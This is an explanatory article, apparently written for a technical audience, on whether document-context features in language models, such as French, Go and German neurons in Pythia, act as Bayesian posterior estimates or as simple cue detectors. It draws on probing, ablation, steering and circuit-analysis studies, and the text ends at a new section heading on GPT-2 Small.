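# Document-level context features in language models, and whether they estimate what kind of document is being read

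## Hidden causes of documents and how a model's activations are read

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Document-context features are variables inside the network whose values depend on the passage as a whole, such as whether it is French or English, Python or Go, a patent or a recipe. These values stay roughly constant from word to word. Researchers have found such features as single neurons in small models, as directions that a simple classifier can pick out, and as entries in very large learned dictionaries.

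It is less clear whether these variables are estimates. A feature that is high on French text might represent something like the probability that the document is French, given all the text so far, or it might just rise whenever French-looking words appear. The two look much the same on ordinary French text, so telling them apart requires being clear about what an estimate would have to do.

### Why the kind of document matters

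The right next word depends on the kind of document it appears in. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives the example of pages about Tim Cook, which might be memes, biographies, interviews or financial reports. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene in a bar. A model that uses only the last few words has no information about the setting, and may well continue the sentence with "three course menu".

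Usually nothing in the text states its kind outright. The kind is then a latent document variable, an unobserved property of the whole document that shapes which tokens appear in it. Call it z. One can picture writing as a draw in two steps, first a value of z and then the tokens given z. A model receives only the tokens, so it has to work backwards, and probability theory fixes how the best prediction comes out:

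p(next token | text) = sum over z of p(z | text) × p(next token | text, z)

The first factor, p(z | text), is the posterior, the probability of each value of z given the tokens so far. The second is the forecast given that value of z. The best forecast is therefore an average of the forecasts for each kind of document, such as French or English, weighted by how probable each kind is. This mixture formula is an identity that holds for any choice of z, so it doesn't constrain how a network computes the right output.

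The idea is older than neural language models. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* credits Iyer and Ostendorf with observing in the 1990s that the sentences in a corpus fall into types by topic or style. Their sentence mixture models typically used four to eight types, each with its own word statistics and its own weight, and the weights summed to one. Anyone can inspect the weights in these models, whereas a modern network has no such weights built in.

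Researchers can test how much z matters in practice by giving the model some of it in advance. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with each document's web address placed before its text matched a standard model's average task performance on 33% less data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that addresses also lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from the start of training, while labels for topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference. The labels may have made no difference mainly because they were coarse, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) got the same speed-up from fine-grained quality scores as from addresses, and a smaller one from fine-grained domain labels. A coarse topic label may add little to what the first few sentences already reveal.

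### One update, with numbers

Suppose a document can only be French or English, and 5% of the training documents are French. The prior, which is the probability of French before any token is read, is therefore 0.05, or odds of 0.05 to 0.95, which is 1 to 19. The first token is twenty times as probable at its position in a French document as in an English one, the second is three times as probable, and the third is half as probable. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each of these likelihood ratios in turn. The resulting probability of French is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

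| | Likelihood ratio | Odds for French | Posterior for French | Added to log-odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | | 0.053 | 0.05 | | −2.94 |
| First token | 20 | 1.05 | 0.51 | +3.00 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 3 | 3.16 | 0.76 | +1.10 | 1.15 |
| Third token | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.61 | −0.69 | 0.46 |

The first token is strong evidence for French, but French documents were so rare that the probability of French is still only slightly above one half. A variable that jumped to "certainly French" at that token would be wrong about half the time.

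The last two columns show the same steps as addition (with small rounding errors). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) writes the rule in this form, with the log posterior odds equal to the log prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. This form is convenient for a neural network, which mostly adds up weighted inputs. The log ratios add correctly only if each one takes the earlier tokens into account, because the tenth "Monsieur" in a letter is much weaker evidence than the first.

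The posterior then affects the prediction of the next token. Suppose "est" has probability 0.04 as the next token if the document is French and 0.001 if it is English (invented figures, kept the same at every position for simplicity). With the prior alone, the mixture formula gives "est" a probability of 0.003. After the three tokens, it gives 0.025, about eight times as much.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, describe a hierarchy of ambiguity in written text, from language through genre and author down to attitude, whose levels resolve at different speeds. A single name identifies the source if one source only writes "Mr. Dursley" and another only "Mr. Wonka", but if two sources use the same words at slightly different rates, the uncertainty shrinks with every token and never quite reaches zero.

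### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position after the last layer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that anything about the document that affects the prediction must reach that vector.

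Attention heads carry information between positions. A head gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and copies over the weighted average of what those positions hold. An average of the French evidence over 500 tokens is no larger than an average over 5, whereas the log-odds is a sum and keeps growing. To turn the average into a total, the network needs an extra mechanism, such as a head that puts most of its attention on the first token of the text and shifts more of it to the cues as they accumulate.

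A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a fixed nonlinear function, which in the simplest case sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. A context neuron is a single neuron that tracks a property of the whole passage.

### Reading activations and changing them

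A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property, such as the language of the passage. The probe sees only the activations, not the text, so if it succeeds, the activations must contain something that correlates with the label, though this may not be the property the researcher had in mind. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that sorted true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on data that contained no negated sentences. When the data included negations, accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe trained on labels also learns how common each label is and how much weight to give each cue, so even if its output behaves like a posterior, the probe may have computed that posterior itself rather than read it from the activations.

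A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, or dictionary feature, has an activation f at every token, which the SAE computes as a weighted sum of the model's activations, with negative values set to zero. The rebuilt vector is a constant vector plus the sum of every entry's direction multiplied by its f. Training minimises the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the f values, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. The SAEs don't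 capture the remaining variance, which could contain document-level information.

Probes and SAEs find correlations. Ablation tests whether the model uses what they find. Researchers fix a neuron or feature to zero, or to its average over many texts, then run the model again and see what it does worse. If the loss rises on French text but not on English, the model was using that neuron for French. Fixing a neuron to its average often disrupts the model less, since the neuron may never be zero in normal operation. A small effect is hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may carry the same information.

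Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The usual method takes the average activation over one set of texts, subtracts the average over a contrasting set, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior in their Bayesian theory of how models learn from their prompts. In the example above, raising the log-odds by 3.00 would have the same effect as one more token with a likelihood ratio of 20. But a push along any direction that the output depends on can make a model write French, so successful steering is only weak evidence that the direction represents log-odds.

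### Five marks of a posterior estimate

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, consider brain activity that seems to represent uncertainty about the tilt of a striped image. This uncertainty depends on the image's contrast, so the activity may only be tracking contrast. To test this, researchers can hold contrast fixed, vary the uncertainty in another way, and check whether the activity still changes with it. Similarly, a document-context feature might be only a detector, which responds to cues for a property without weighing them against a prior, rival explanations or the amount of text read. An estimate of the posterior should have five characteristics that a detector lacks.

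A feature that estimates whether a document is French should accumulate evidence as the text gets longer. Ten tokens that weakly suggest French should count for more than one, and the log-odds should keep rising over a passage of steady evidence. A detector, by contrast, gives much the same value after 20 tokens as after 2,000, or it jumps at each cue and falls back in between. Staying active is not enough to show accumulation, since a switch that turns on at the first French word and never turns off also stays active.

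Before any text, a feature that estimates the document's kind should start from a prior that matches the training data, which is −2.94 in the example. In a second model trained on half French and half English, the feature's value on the same ambiguous opening should be 2.94 higher. A detector starts from "no cue yet" whatever the training mix.

Evidence for one cause can lower the probability of another. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for French, 0.40 for Spanish and 0.10 for English, and the next token has probability 0.01 in French, 0.05 in Spanish and almost none in English. The posterior for French drops to 0.20, even though the token is valid French. A French detector's activation would hold steady or rise. This is probably the cleanest of the five tests, because the two hypotheses predict different changes on the same token.

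The fourth mark of an estimate is calibration, which means that when the feature indicates an 80% probability of French, the document should be French 80% of the time. A detector's activation need not match any frequency. The usual measure of calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. But a raw activation has no units, so researchers must first map it to a probability, and a flexible enough map can make almost any informative feature look calibrated. Templeton and colleagues noticed that their features become less specific at weak activations and suggested that activation strength might encode confidence. They also listed more mundane explanations, including that a feature responds weakly to related ideas or that the SAE separates features imperfectly.

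The last mark is that changing the feature should shift the forecast by the amount the mixture formula gives. If the posterior changes from 0.05 to 0.61, the probability of "est" should rise from 0.003 to 0.025, and the probability of words that only the English specialist favours should fall. A detector can also affect the output, and ablating it can hurt the forecast, but the size of the effect would match the formula only by chance. Walker and colleagues have a looser requirement, which they call functionality, that the activity must make a difference to behaviour.

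All of these come in degrees, and a feature could have some without the others.

### Why good prediction does not settle the matter

A model can predict well without computing the posterior, even though the posterior appears in the formula. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, review a long tradition in which statisticians write down the rule for predicting the next observation directly, with no hidden variable and no prior. If the order of the observations carries no information, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti guarantees that some prior and some hidden variable would have produced the same rule. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) applies this to models that predict one item at a time, whose probabilities alone are enough to define a Bayesian model. The order of words does matter,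 so the theorem does not apply directly to text, but it shows that a posterior can be implicit in a model's predictions without the model computing it.

Riechers and colleagues give a simple example in which someone draws a coin from a bag of coins with different biases and flips it repeatedly. The best forecast averages over the coins, weighted by their posterior probabilities, but a predictor only has to keep the number of heads and the number of flips, because those two counts determine the forecast. The log-odds between any two coins is a weighted sum of the two counts plus a constant, so a linear probe would recover the log-odds perfectly from a network that only counts. More generally, *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that training can determine a summary sufficient for the best prediction only up to an invertible transformation. The loss does not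 require a network to give the posterior its own neuron or direction.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) show that models can predict text equally well but differ in how easily a probe can read a document's hidden causes from their activations. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. Some models saw labels for one, three or all five choices in front of half their training sequences, and others never saw any. On test sequences without labels, next-token loss was practically identical: at position 5 it was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with all five. But on five-token prompts, linear probes trained to recover the choices did about as badly as guessing for the models trained with three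 or five labels, and clearly better for the model trained without labels. At 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

The models did behave differently, but average loss was too coarse a measure to show it. Asked to continue a five-token prompt, the model without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, the one with three labels 7%, and the one with five labels never. The failure of a linear probe also leaves open the possibility that the information was present in a nonlinear form. The experiment does show that we can't infer from a good loss that a model stores a posterior.

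A theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) supports the other side. The paper assumes that discrete hidden concepts generate the text, and shows that under certain conditions the final vector of a well-trained model is approximately a linear transformation of the log posteriors of those concepts, plus a constant. If so, linear probes for French work because the vector contains log posteriors. The argument is serious, and it would explain much of why simple directions work at all. But it covers only the final vector, while an MLP neuron or an SAE feature may be many layers earlier. The concepts must also include everything in the context that is relevant to the next token, which is far more than a document's language or genre. And the approximation requires the context and the next token together to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. This condition is hardest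 to meet early in a document, where an estimate and a detector would differ most.

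## Neurons for French, Go code and patents in Pythia

An early systematic search for document-context features looked at single neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained all of them on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, for the same number of steps and in the same order, which makes it easier to study how a feature changes with model size.

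### How a sparse probe finds a neuron

An ordinary probe can put weight on every neuron in a layer, so it doesn't show which neurons carry information about French. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. With k = 1, it is a threshold on one neuron's activation. If that is enough to separate French from other languages, the neuron is a candidate for a French neuron.

Finding the best k neurons among thousands is hard in general because there are so many subsets to try, but a crude method did about as well as the exact one at k = 1. It gives each neuron a score:

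score = average activation on French − average activation on everything else

The method keeps the k neurons with the highest scores and fits a logistic regression to those alone. Averaged over all the models and features in the study, the best layer's top neuron reached an F1 score of 0.83 on held-out text, against 0.57 for a random choice. (F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the French examples and raises few false alarms.)

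A label such as "French" applies to a whole sequence, whereas a neuron has a value at every token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over the sequence and used the average as the probe's input. Others have since done the same, including *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which also tried the maximum but kept the average because it was slightly more accurate. But a neuron that fires only on French nouns also has a high average on French text. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues took the neurons they had found and recorded their activations at each token.

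The fitted probes can't show whether a neuron's baseline reflects a prior, such as the share of French in the Pile. Each label covered about 11% of its dataset, but the regression weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally. The probes' outputs are therefore based on even prior odds, whatever the neuron does.

### The three sets of labels

The natural-language dataset contains 28,084 sequences in nine languages from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. Each sequence comes from a random place in its document, partly to avoid openings that reveal the speaker's country. But all the text is parliamentary speech in a similar style, so a probe could in principle pick out a neuron that responds to French political speeches rather than to French in general.

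The programming-language labels covered 5,397 GitHub files in nine languages, including Go, Python and Java. An automatic recogniser labelled the files, and the dataset included only those it labelled with over 90% confidence. The average excluded the first 50 tokens of each file, since files often open with a licence or other boilerplate. Accuracy was lowest for HTML and XML, which can contain a lot of plain text.

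The last set had 8,413 sequences from nine parts of the Pile, including US patents, medical abstracts, Wikipedia and emails from the company Enron. The label for each sequence is its source. Sources differ in subject, vocabulary and layout, so a neuron that picks out patents could be responding to any of these.

### Activations inside and outside the context

The paper presents three neurons in detail, one each for French, Go code and US patents, and 21 more in an appendix. Each fires almost only on tokens in its own context. Context neurons like these appeared mostly in the middle layers.

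The paper then compares the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model (1B.L6.N3108 in the paper's notation) activates on it only in Go code. Because the word is identical in every language, the neuron must also depend on something earlier in the file. The comparison doesn't show whether that is evidence gathered over hundreds of tokens or one piece of Go syntax on the previous line.

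Gurnee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect dedicated neurons for such properties. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons, which is called superposition. This works well for two-word phrases like "social security", because a token can complete only one such phrase at a time and a neuron can detect the phrase sharply from its two words. But a text can be French and have many other features at once, and the model may have to compile "many tiny pieces of evidence" to detect that it is French. They suggest that models may therefore represent such a property as a continuous variable associated with its probability.

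That explanation, which they did not test, is close to the posterior hypothesis. They also suggest that a neuron may apply a threshold to the evidence, because a file either is Python or isn't. The neurons in Pythia use a smooth version of the function that sets negative values to zero. A neuron whose input was the log-odds for French would therefore preserve differences between high values and flatten most differences between low ones, so its output could match the log-odds over only part of the range.

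### What ablation costs in small and large models

Ablating each neuron by setting it to zero at every token clearly raised the loss in that neuron's own context and hardly changed it elsewhere. The rise is more informative than the lack of change elsewhere, because the neuron's output is already close to zero outside its context and ablation changes almost nothing there.

Ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the loss before ablation were 3 in both models (an invented figure, in natural-log units per token), ablation would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 21% in the smaller model and about 0.6% in the larger one.

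The paper names French only for the 8% figure, so the two numbers may not describe neurons for the same context. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) ablated neurons for the same context, French, in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The damage to French was again smaller in the larger models. They concluded that neurons with a single meaning decline as models grow, and that this decline helps performance.

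Later evidence on this conclusion is mixed. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, sampled 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and measured how much each neuron's response to the label it responded to most strongly stood out from its response to all the text. It stood out less in larger models on all three of the label sets above. But dedicated context neurons are rare, so a random sample contains mostly other neurons. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) found no clear relation between model size and the degree to which neurons have a single meaning. In the original study, small sets of neurons tended to identify programming languages better as models grew, which is hard to reconcile with dedicated neurons generally disappearing.

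Redundancy is probably a better explanation. The larger model has 524,288 neurons and the smaller one 12,288, about 43 times fewer, and the reported effect of removing one neuron is 40 times smaller in the larger model. Two data points can't establish a law, but this is what one would expect if many neurons contributed to the same function. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found many near-duplicate neurons in another family of models, including many that always fire on non-English text, though few had identical weights. One explanation they favour is that each neuron computes the same feature with its own errors, and the model gets a better value by combining them. If French works this way, any estimate comes from the group as a whole, and removing one neuron should have little effect.

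Some of the redundancy may come from splitting, where several specific neurons in a larger model replace one general neuron in a smaller model. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A French neuron could similarly split into neurons for French news and French legal text, and ablating one would leave the other intact. Some other contextual features only have their own neuron once the model is large enough.

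Later layers may also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar repair after ablating single heads, though it was noisy and incomplete. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that researchers can't tell from one ablation whether a backup switched on or a component was responding in proportion to its input, as it always does. Much of this evidence concerns attention heads, so it is unclear how much repair follows the loss of a context neuron.

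The 0.2% therefore doesn't show that the larger model makes little use of the fact that a text is French, and ablating one neuron can't test whether the forecast shifts by the amount the mixture formula gives. Even the 8% combines what the neuron adds directly to the forecast with what it enables in later layers. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes these two effects for a German neuron.

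### Comments and French names

Many of the code neurons do not fire inside code comments. An English comment doesn't change the language of a Go file, and the code resumes when the comment ends, so a model that estimated the file's language should keep that estimate through the comment. These neurons seem to track something narrower, such as whether the current token is Go code.

That narrower property could still be a hidden cause, but one that lasts for a few lines rather than the whole file. It also helps prediction, because the next word in a comment is usually ordinary prose. The model may store the file's language elsewhere and combine it with a signal for "this is code" to produce the neuron's value. Measuring the neuron on the first token after a long comment would test this. If it returned immediately to its level before the comment, before any new Go syntax appeared, the model must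 have kept the file's language somewhere.

The French neuron has the opposite fault, firing in non-French text on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. This is harder to reconcile with a posterior probability that the document is French. If a model has read 100 English tokens, each twice as probable in an English document as in a French one, the log-odds for French have fallen by 69. A French name that is a thousand times more probable in a French document adds back only 6.9, so the probability of French is still effectively zero. A detector for French-looking words would fire on the name whatever the earlier tokens were.

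English texts sometimes switch into French for a title or a quotation, and a French name may make such a switch more likely. A neuron that estimated the language of the next few words could therefore reasonably activate slightly more after such a name. The paper doesn't report how much the activation rises or whether a long English context dampens it, though both matter a great deal. The comments and the names both suggest that these neurons follow the current stretch of text more closely than the document, so the evidence so far leans against the document-level reading.

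### Why a neuron's meaning is so hard to prove

Gurnee and colleagues believe each of these neurons has a single meaning, but stress that this is extremely difficult to prove. For the French neuron, a proof would require defining what counts as French, including whether a French surname in an English sentence does, and then checking billions of tokens to confirm that the neuron's activations match that definition.

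Rare exceptions are the most serious obstacle. If a neuron also fires on something that occurs once in 10 million tokens, a sample the size of the 14-million-token Europarl set would contain it only once or twice, too rarely to show up in averages or histograms. The authors recommend checking by hand the strongest activations in text that is unlikely to contain much French.

They ran into a version of this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare among the comparison tokens to affect the score. Extra meanings like this prevent a neuron from representing a posterior, because the value of a neuron that also fires on something unrelated to French can't consistently match the probability of French.

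### What averaging hides

Averaging over a sequence also removes the order of the activations, which would show whether evidence accumulates. For example, three neurons could all average 1 over a French passage of 512 tokens if one stays at 1, another climbs steadily from 0 to 2, and a third is at 8 on every eighth token and 0 otherwise. The probe would receive the same value from all three, although only the climbing one looks like a running total of evidence.

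The later token-by-token recordings help, but the paper presents them as histograms. A histogram would show the neuron that jumps but would not distinguish the steady climb from the same values in random order.

An estimate should change most at the start of a passage, but the start has little effect on these averages because the first 20 tokens make up only about 4% of a 512-token sequence. The code experiments excluded the first 50 tokens, which was sensible for avoiding licences but also removed the period when a model would be identifying the programming language.

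Averaging over neurons can mislead in a similar way. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) measured how activations changed as researchers removed more of the preceding text. The average over 100 neurons in a layer declined smoothly, but a typical neuron's activation changed in jumps at important tokens. A smooth average could therefore come from neurons that each respond abruptly to a few cues.

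## What the German neuron in Pythia does with its signal

Ablating a context neuron shows how much worse the model's predictions become without it, but not how the neuron improves them. A German neuron might directly make German words more likely, or later parts of the network might depend on its output. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, a 2023 workshop paper by Quirke, Heindrich, Gurnee and Nanda, examines both possibilities for a Pythia neuron that activates on German text.

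Quirke and colleagues found that the German neuron in Pythia directly raises the probability of tokens that are common in German. It also enables neurons in later layers that continue German n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). These later neurons activate only if the German neuron is active, so the researchers call the n-grams contextual.

### How a German word gets its last piece

To illustrate the circuit, suppose the model's vocabulary splits the German word "Schönheit" (beauty) into "Schön", "he" and "it". If the model has read a German passage as far as "he", the next token should be "it". In English, "he" and "it" are both common words, but "it" rarely comes straight after "he".

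Attention heads in the early layers bring information about the preceding tokens to the position of "he". Pythia computes attention and the MLP in each layer in parallel, from the same input, so a neuron can't use the output of attention heads in its own layer. Evidence that the preceding tokens are German must therefore come from earlier layers. If there is enough of it, the German neuron activates and adds its output vector to the residual stream.

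Part of the effect then goes straight to the output, where the vector raises the scores of common German tokens, such as "der" and "und", whatever the last word was. This favours German in general but gives little reason to expect "it".

The rest of the effect passes through neurons in later layers. These neurons activate only when their input includes both the German neuron's vector and the information that the last two tokens were "Schön" and "he", and they then raise the score of "it". If researchers ablate the German neuron, the later neurons stay off and "it" loses most of its boost.

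In the real circuit, the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons. A model like this would produce "Schönheit" through a group of late neurons that each contribute to several continuations.

### Separating direct from indirect effects

Researchers can separate the neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers by running the model once normally and once with the neuron ablated, then combining parts of the two runs. To measure the direct effect, they remove the neuron's vector from the output but give the later layers the activations from the normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the vector in the output but give the later layers the activations from the ablated run.

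Suppose that the German neuron adds 0.3 to the log-odds of "it" directly and that the later neurons add another 2.0. Without either, "it" has a probability of 0.20. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Direct contribution | Contribution through later neurons | Probability of "it" | Loss on "it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Removed | Present | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Present | Removed | 0.25 | 1.38 |
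| Removed | Removed | 0.20 | 1.61 |

Removing the neuron's direct contribution raises the loss by about 0.1, and removing its indirect contribution raises it by 1.04. Removing both raises it by 1.27, more than the sum of the two, because a given fall in log-odds raises the loss more when the probability is already low. The direct and indirect shares of an ablation effect therefore needn't add up to 100%.

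In Pythia, the German neuron's direct effect appears as a boost to German unigrams, and its indirect effect includes the contextual n-grams. Quirke and colleagues chose n-grams that rely strongly on the neuron, so the indirect effect on these is probably larger than on German text in general. They are confident that predicting such n-grams is an important function of the neuron, but not that it is the only one. They studied one neuron in depth, in one family of models, and the balance of direct and indirect effects might be different for a French or Go neuron.

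The value that replaces the neuron's activation also matters. Quirke and colleagues replaced the activation with its average over a restricted part of the training text, not with zero. An average over text in other languages, for example, gives the later layers an input they often receive, the one that accompanies non-German text.

### Two working parts that combined later

EleutherAI released Pythia's weights from many points in training, so researchers can repeat the same measurements at each checkpoint. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* reports that both parts of the circuit formed early and functioned independently. The German neuron was already useful, in part because it made common German tokens more likely, and the n-gram neurons made the right completions more likely without it. The two parts began working together only later. The German neuron's importance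 and the dependence of particular n-grams on it grew gradually over training.

Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, one that forms from existing circuits. Earlier work had suggested that such circuits form suddenly. According to an influential account of how models improve, each ability consists of small pieces, and the model learns each piece in a short burst. The two parts of the German circuit may fit that account, but their combination doesn't.

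*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that language models overfit to n-grams of increasing length as training goes on, whatever their size, architecture or data. The early steps fit this pattern, because a neuron that just favours common German words is something one would expect a model to learn early.

The loss did not fall when the parts combined, so it is harder to explain why they combined at all. The authors suspect that the change helps manage the model's internal memory and reduce superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give an example of the problem that a gate might solve. One neuron in the second layer of the 70-million-parameter model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", so its activation is ambiguous to later layers. When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest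 activations were on the "he" of German words starting with "Schönhe". If late n-gram neurons similarly respond to n-grams from several languages, a German signal could keep their German meaning from interfering in English text.

There may also be a simpler reason why the loss did not fall. "Schönhe" is already almost conclusive evidence of German, and the next token is very likely to be "it" in any document, including an English essay that quotes the word. A separate signal that the text is German therefore adds little to a neuron that recognises the whole n-gram. The gate should help prediction most where an n-gram is ambiguous between languages, as with "am", which is an English verb and also the start of the German phrase "am Ende" (at the end).

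### The early crowd of context neurons

The neuron that ended up in the circuit was one of many highly accurate context neurons that formed at about the same time early in training. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* reports that the model later unlearned most of them. The few that remained gradually became important to its performance.

Ablating the early neurons hardly affected the loss, so a neuron can be very good at separating German from other text while the model makes almost no use of it. Redundancy could explain some of this, as with the French neurons in larger models. Quirke and colleagues don't claim to know why the neurons formed so early or why there were so many. They compare the early neurons with neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, which also form early and then disappear, but do affect performance while they last.

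Related work suggests two possible explanations. One is that the early neurons may be a preliminary version of a more specialised circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces how Pythia makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. In the finished 1-billion-parameter model, the isolated part of the circuit runs from ten neurons at the subject through one attention head to eight neurons that control the verb. Early in training, the agreement circuits in this model and in ten separately trained 410-million-parameter models were diffuse, and they generally became sparser. The paper hypothesises that a diffuse circuit first emerges, partly by chance, from whatever features help, and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

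The other possibility is that many of the early neurons were crude word detectors, which the model replaced once it had something better. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that before training, the neurons most specific to a concept are concentrated in the first layer, where an untrained network can only pick up on shared words. They were even more concentrated there at step 1,000, but by step 100,000 they were distributed very differently across layers. The early layers also lost some of their information about which language the text was in. The paper doesn't trace the German neurons in Pythia, so it supports this explanation only by analogy.

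The early neurons may appear suddenly because of the warm-up that usually begins training, during which the size of each update to the weights rises from near zero. Quirke and colleagues saw many abilities improve at once at about the time of the warm-up, and they could not rule out that it was responsible. Changing the length of the warm-up would help test this. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) retrained two small Pythia models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, though for other purposes. If the context neurons appeared later in such models, the warm-up would be the likely cause.

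The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also makes it hard to tell whether a change was sudden. The early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the next is at step 1,000. The model processes about 2 million tokens per step, so anything that develops between steps 512 and 1,000 looks like a jump even if it took nearly a billion tokens.

A study that starts too late in training can miss short-lived features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes dictionaries fitted jointly to many checkpoints of the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. In the selected dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24.1% of the features peaked early and then decayed. In a new dictionary for the same model, fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%. This doesn't cast doubt on the early German neurons, because neurons are fixed units that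 don't have to be fitted.

### A switch or a weight

In both the circuit and the mixture formula, the prediction after "am" depends on whether the text is German. The formula weights the German forecast by the probability that the text is German, while a switch would give it either full weight or none. The table compares the formula with a switch that turns on when German is more likely than not, using "Ende" after "am" as the example. The probabilities of "Ende" are the same invented ones used for "est" earlier, 0.04 if the text is German and 0.001 if it is English.

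| Probability of German | "Ende" under the mixture formula | "Ende" under a switch | Rise in log-probability under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 2.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 3.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 3.64 |

The switch does badly in the middle rows but is nearly right when the language is almost certain, as it is for most of a long document. Training on average loss therefore only weakly favors learning anything better than a switch.

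The evidence from Pythia doesn't show whether the circuit acts as a switch or responds by degrees. Quirke and colleagues describe late neurons that activate only if the German neuron is active, but a graded neuron with a threshold can do the same. Suppose that recognising the n-gram adds 1.5 to a late neuron's input, that the German neuron adds anything from 0 to 1.5, and that the late neuron activates by the amount its input exceeds 2. It stays off until the German neuron contributes more than 0.5, and above that its activation rises steadily. An ablation compares the German neuron's normal value with a single replacement, so it couldn't distinguish this late neuron from a true switch.

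To tell a mixture from a switch, researchers could fix the German neuron at a series of intermediate values and record the probability of "Ende" at each one. They would have to be careful about the scale, because neurons contribute to the output roughly in log-probability, where even a perfect mixture could look like a switch that turns on early. The last column of the table shows that a correct mixture has already produced 64% of the full 3.69 rise in log-probability when German is only 25% likely.

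A smooth response alone wouldn't show that the German neuron estimates the probability that a text is German. Its value would also have to follow that probability in ordinary text, including openings where the language is unclear, and the published circuit doesn't establish that it does. Gradual growth during training isn't evidence either way, because a connection can strengthen slowly over thousands of training steps and still act as a switch in the finished model.

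## How GPT-2 Small tells British from American English

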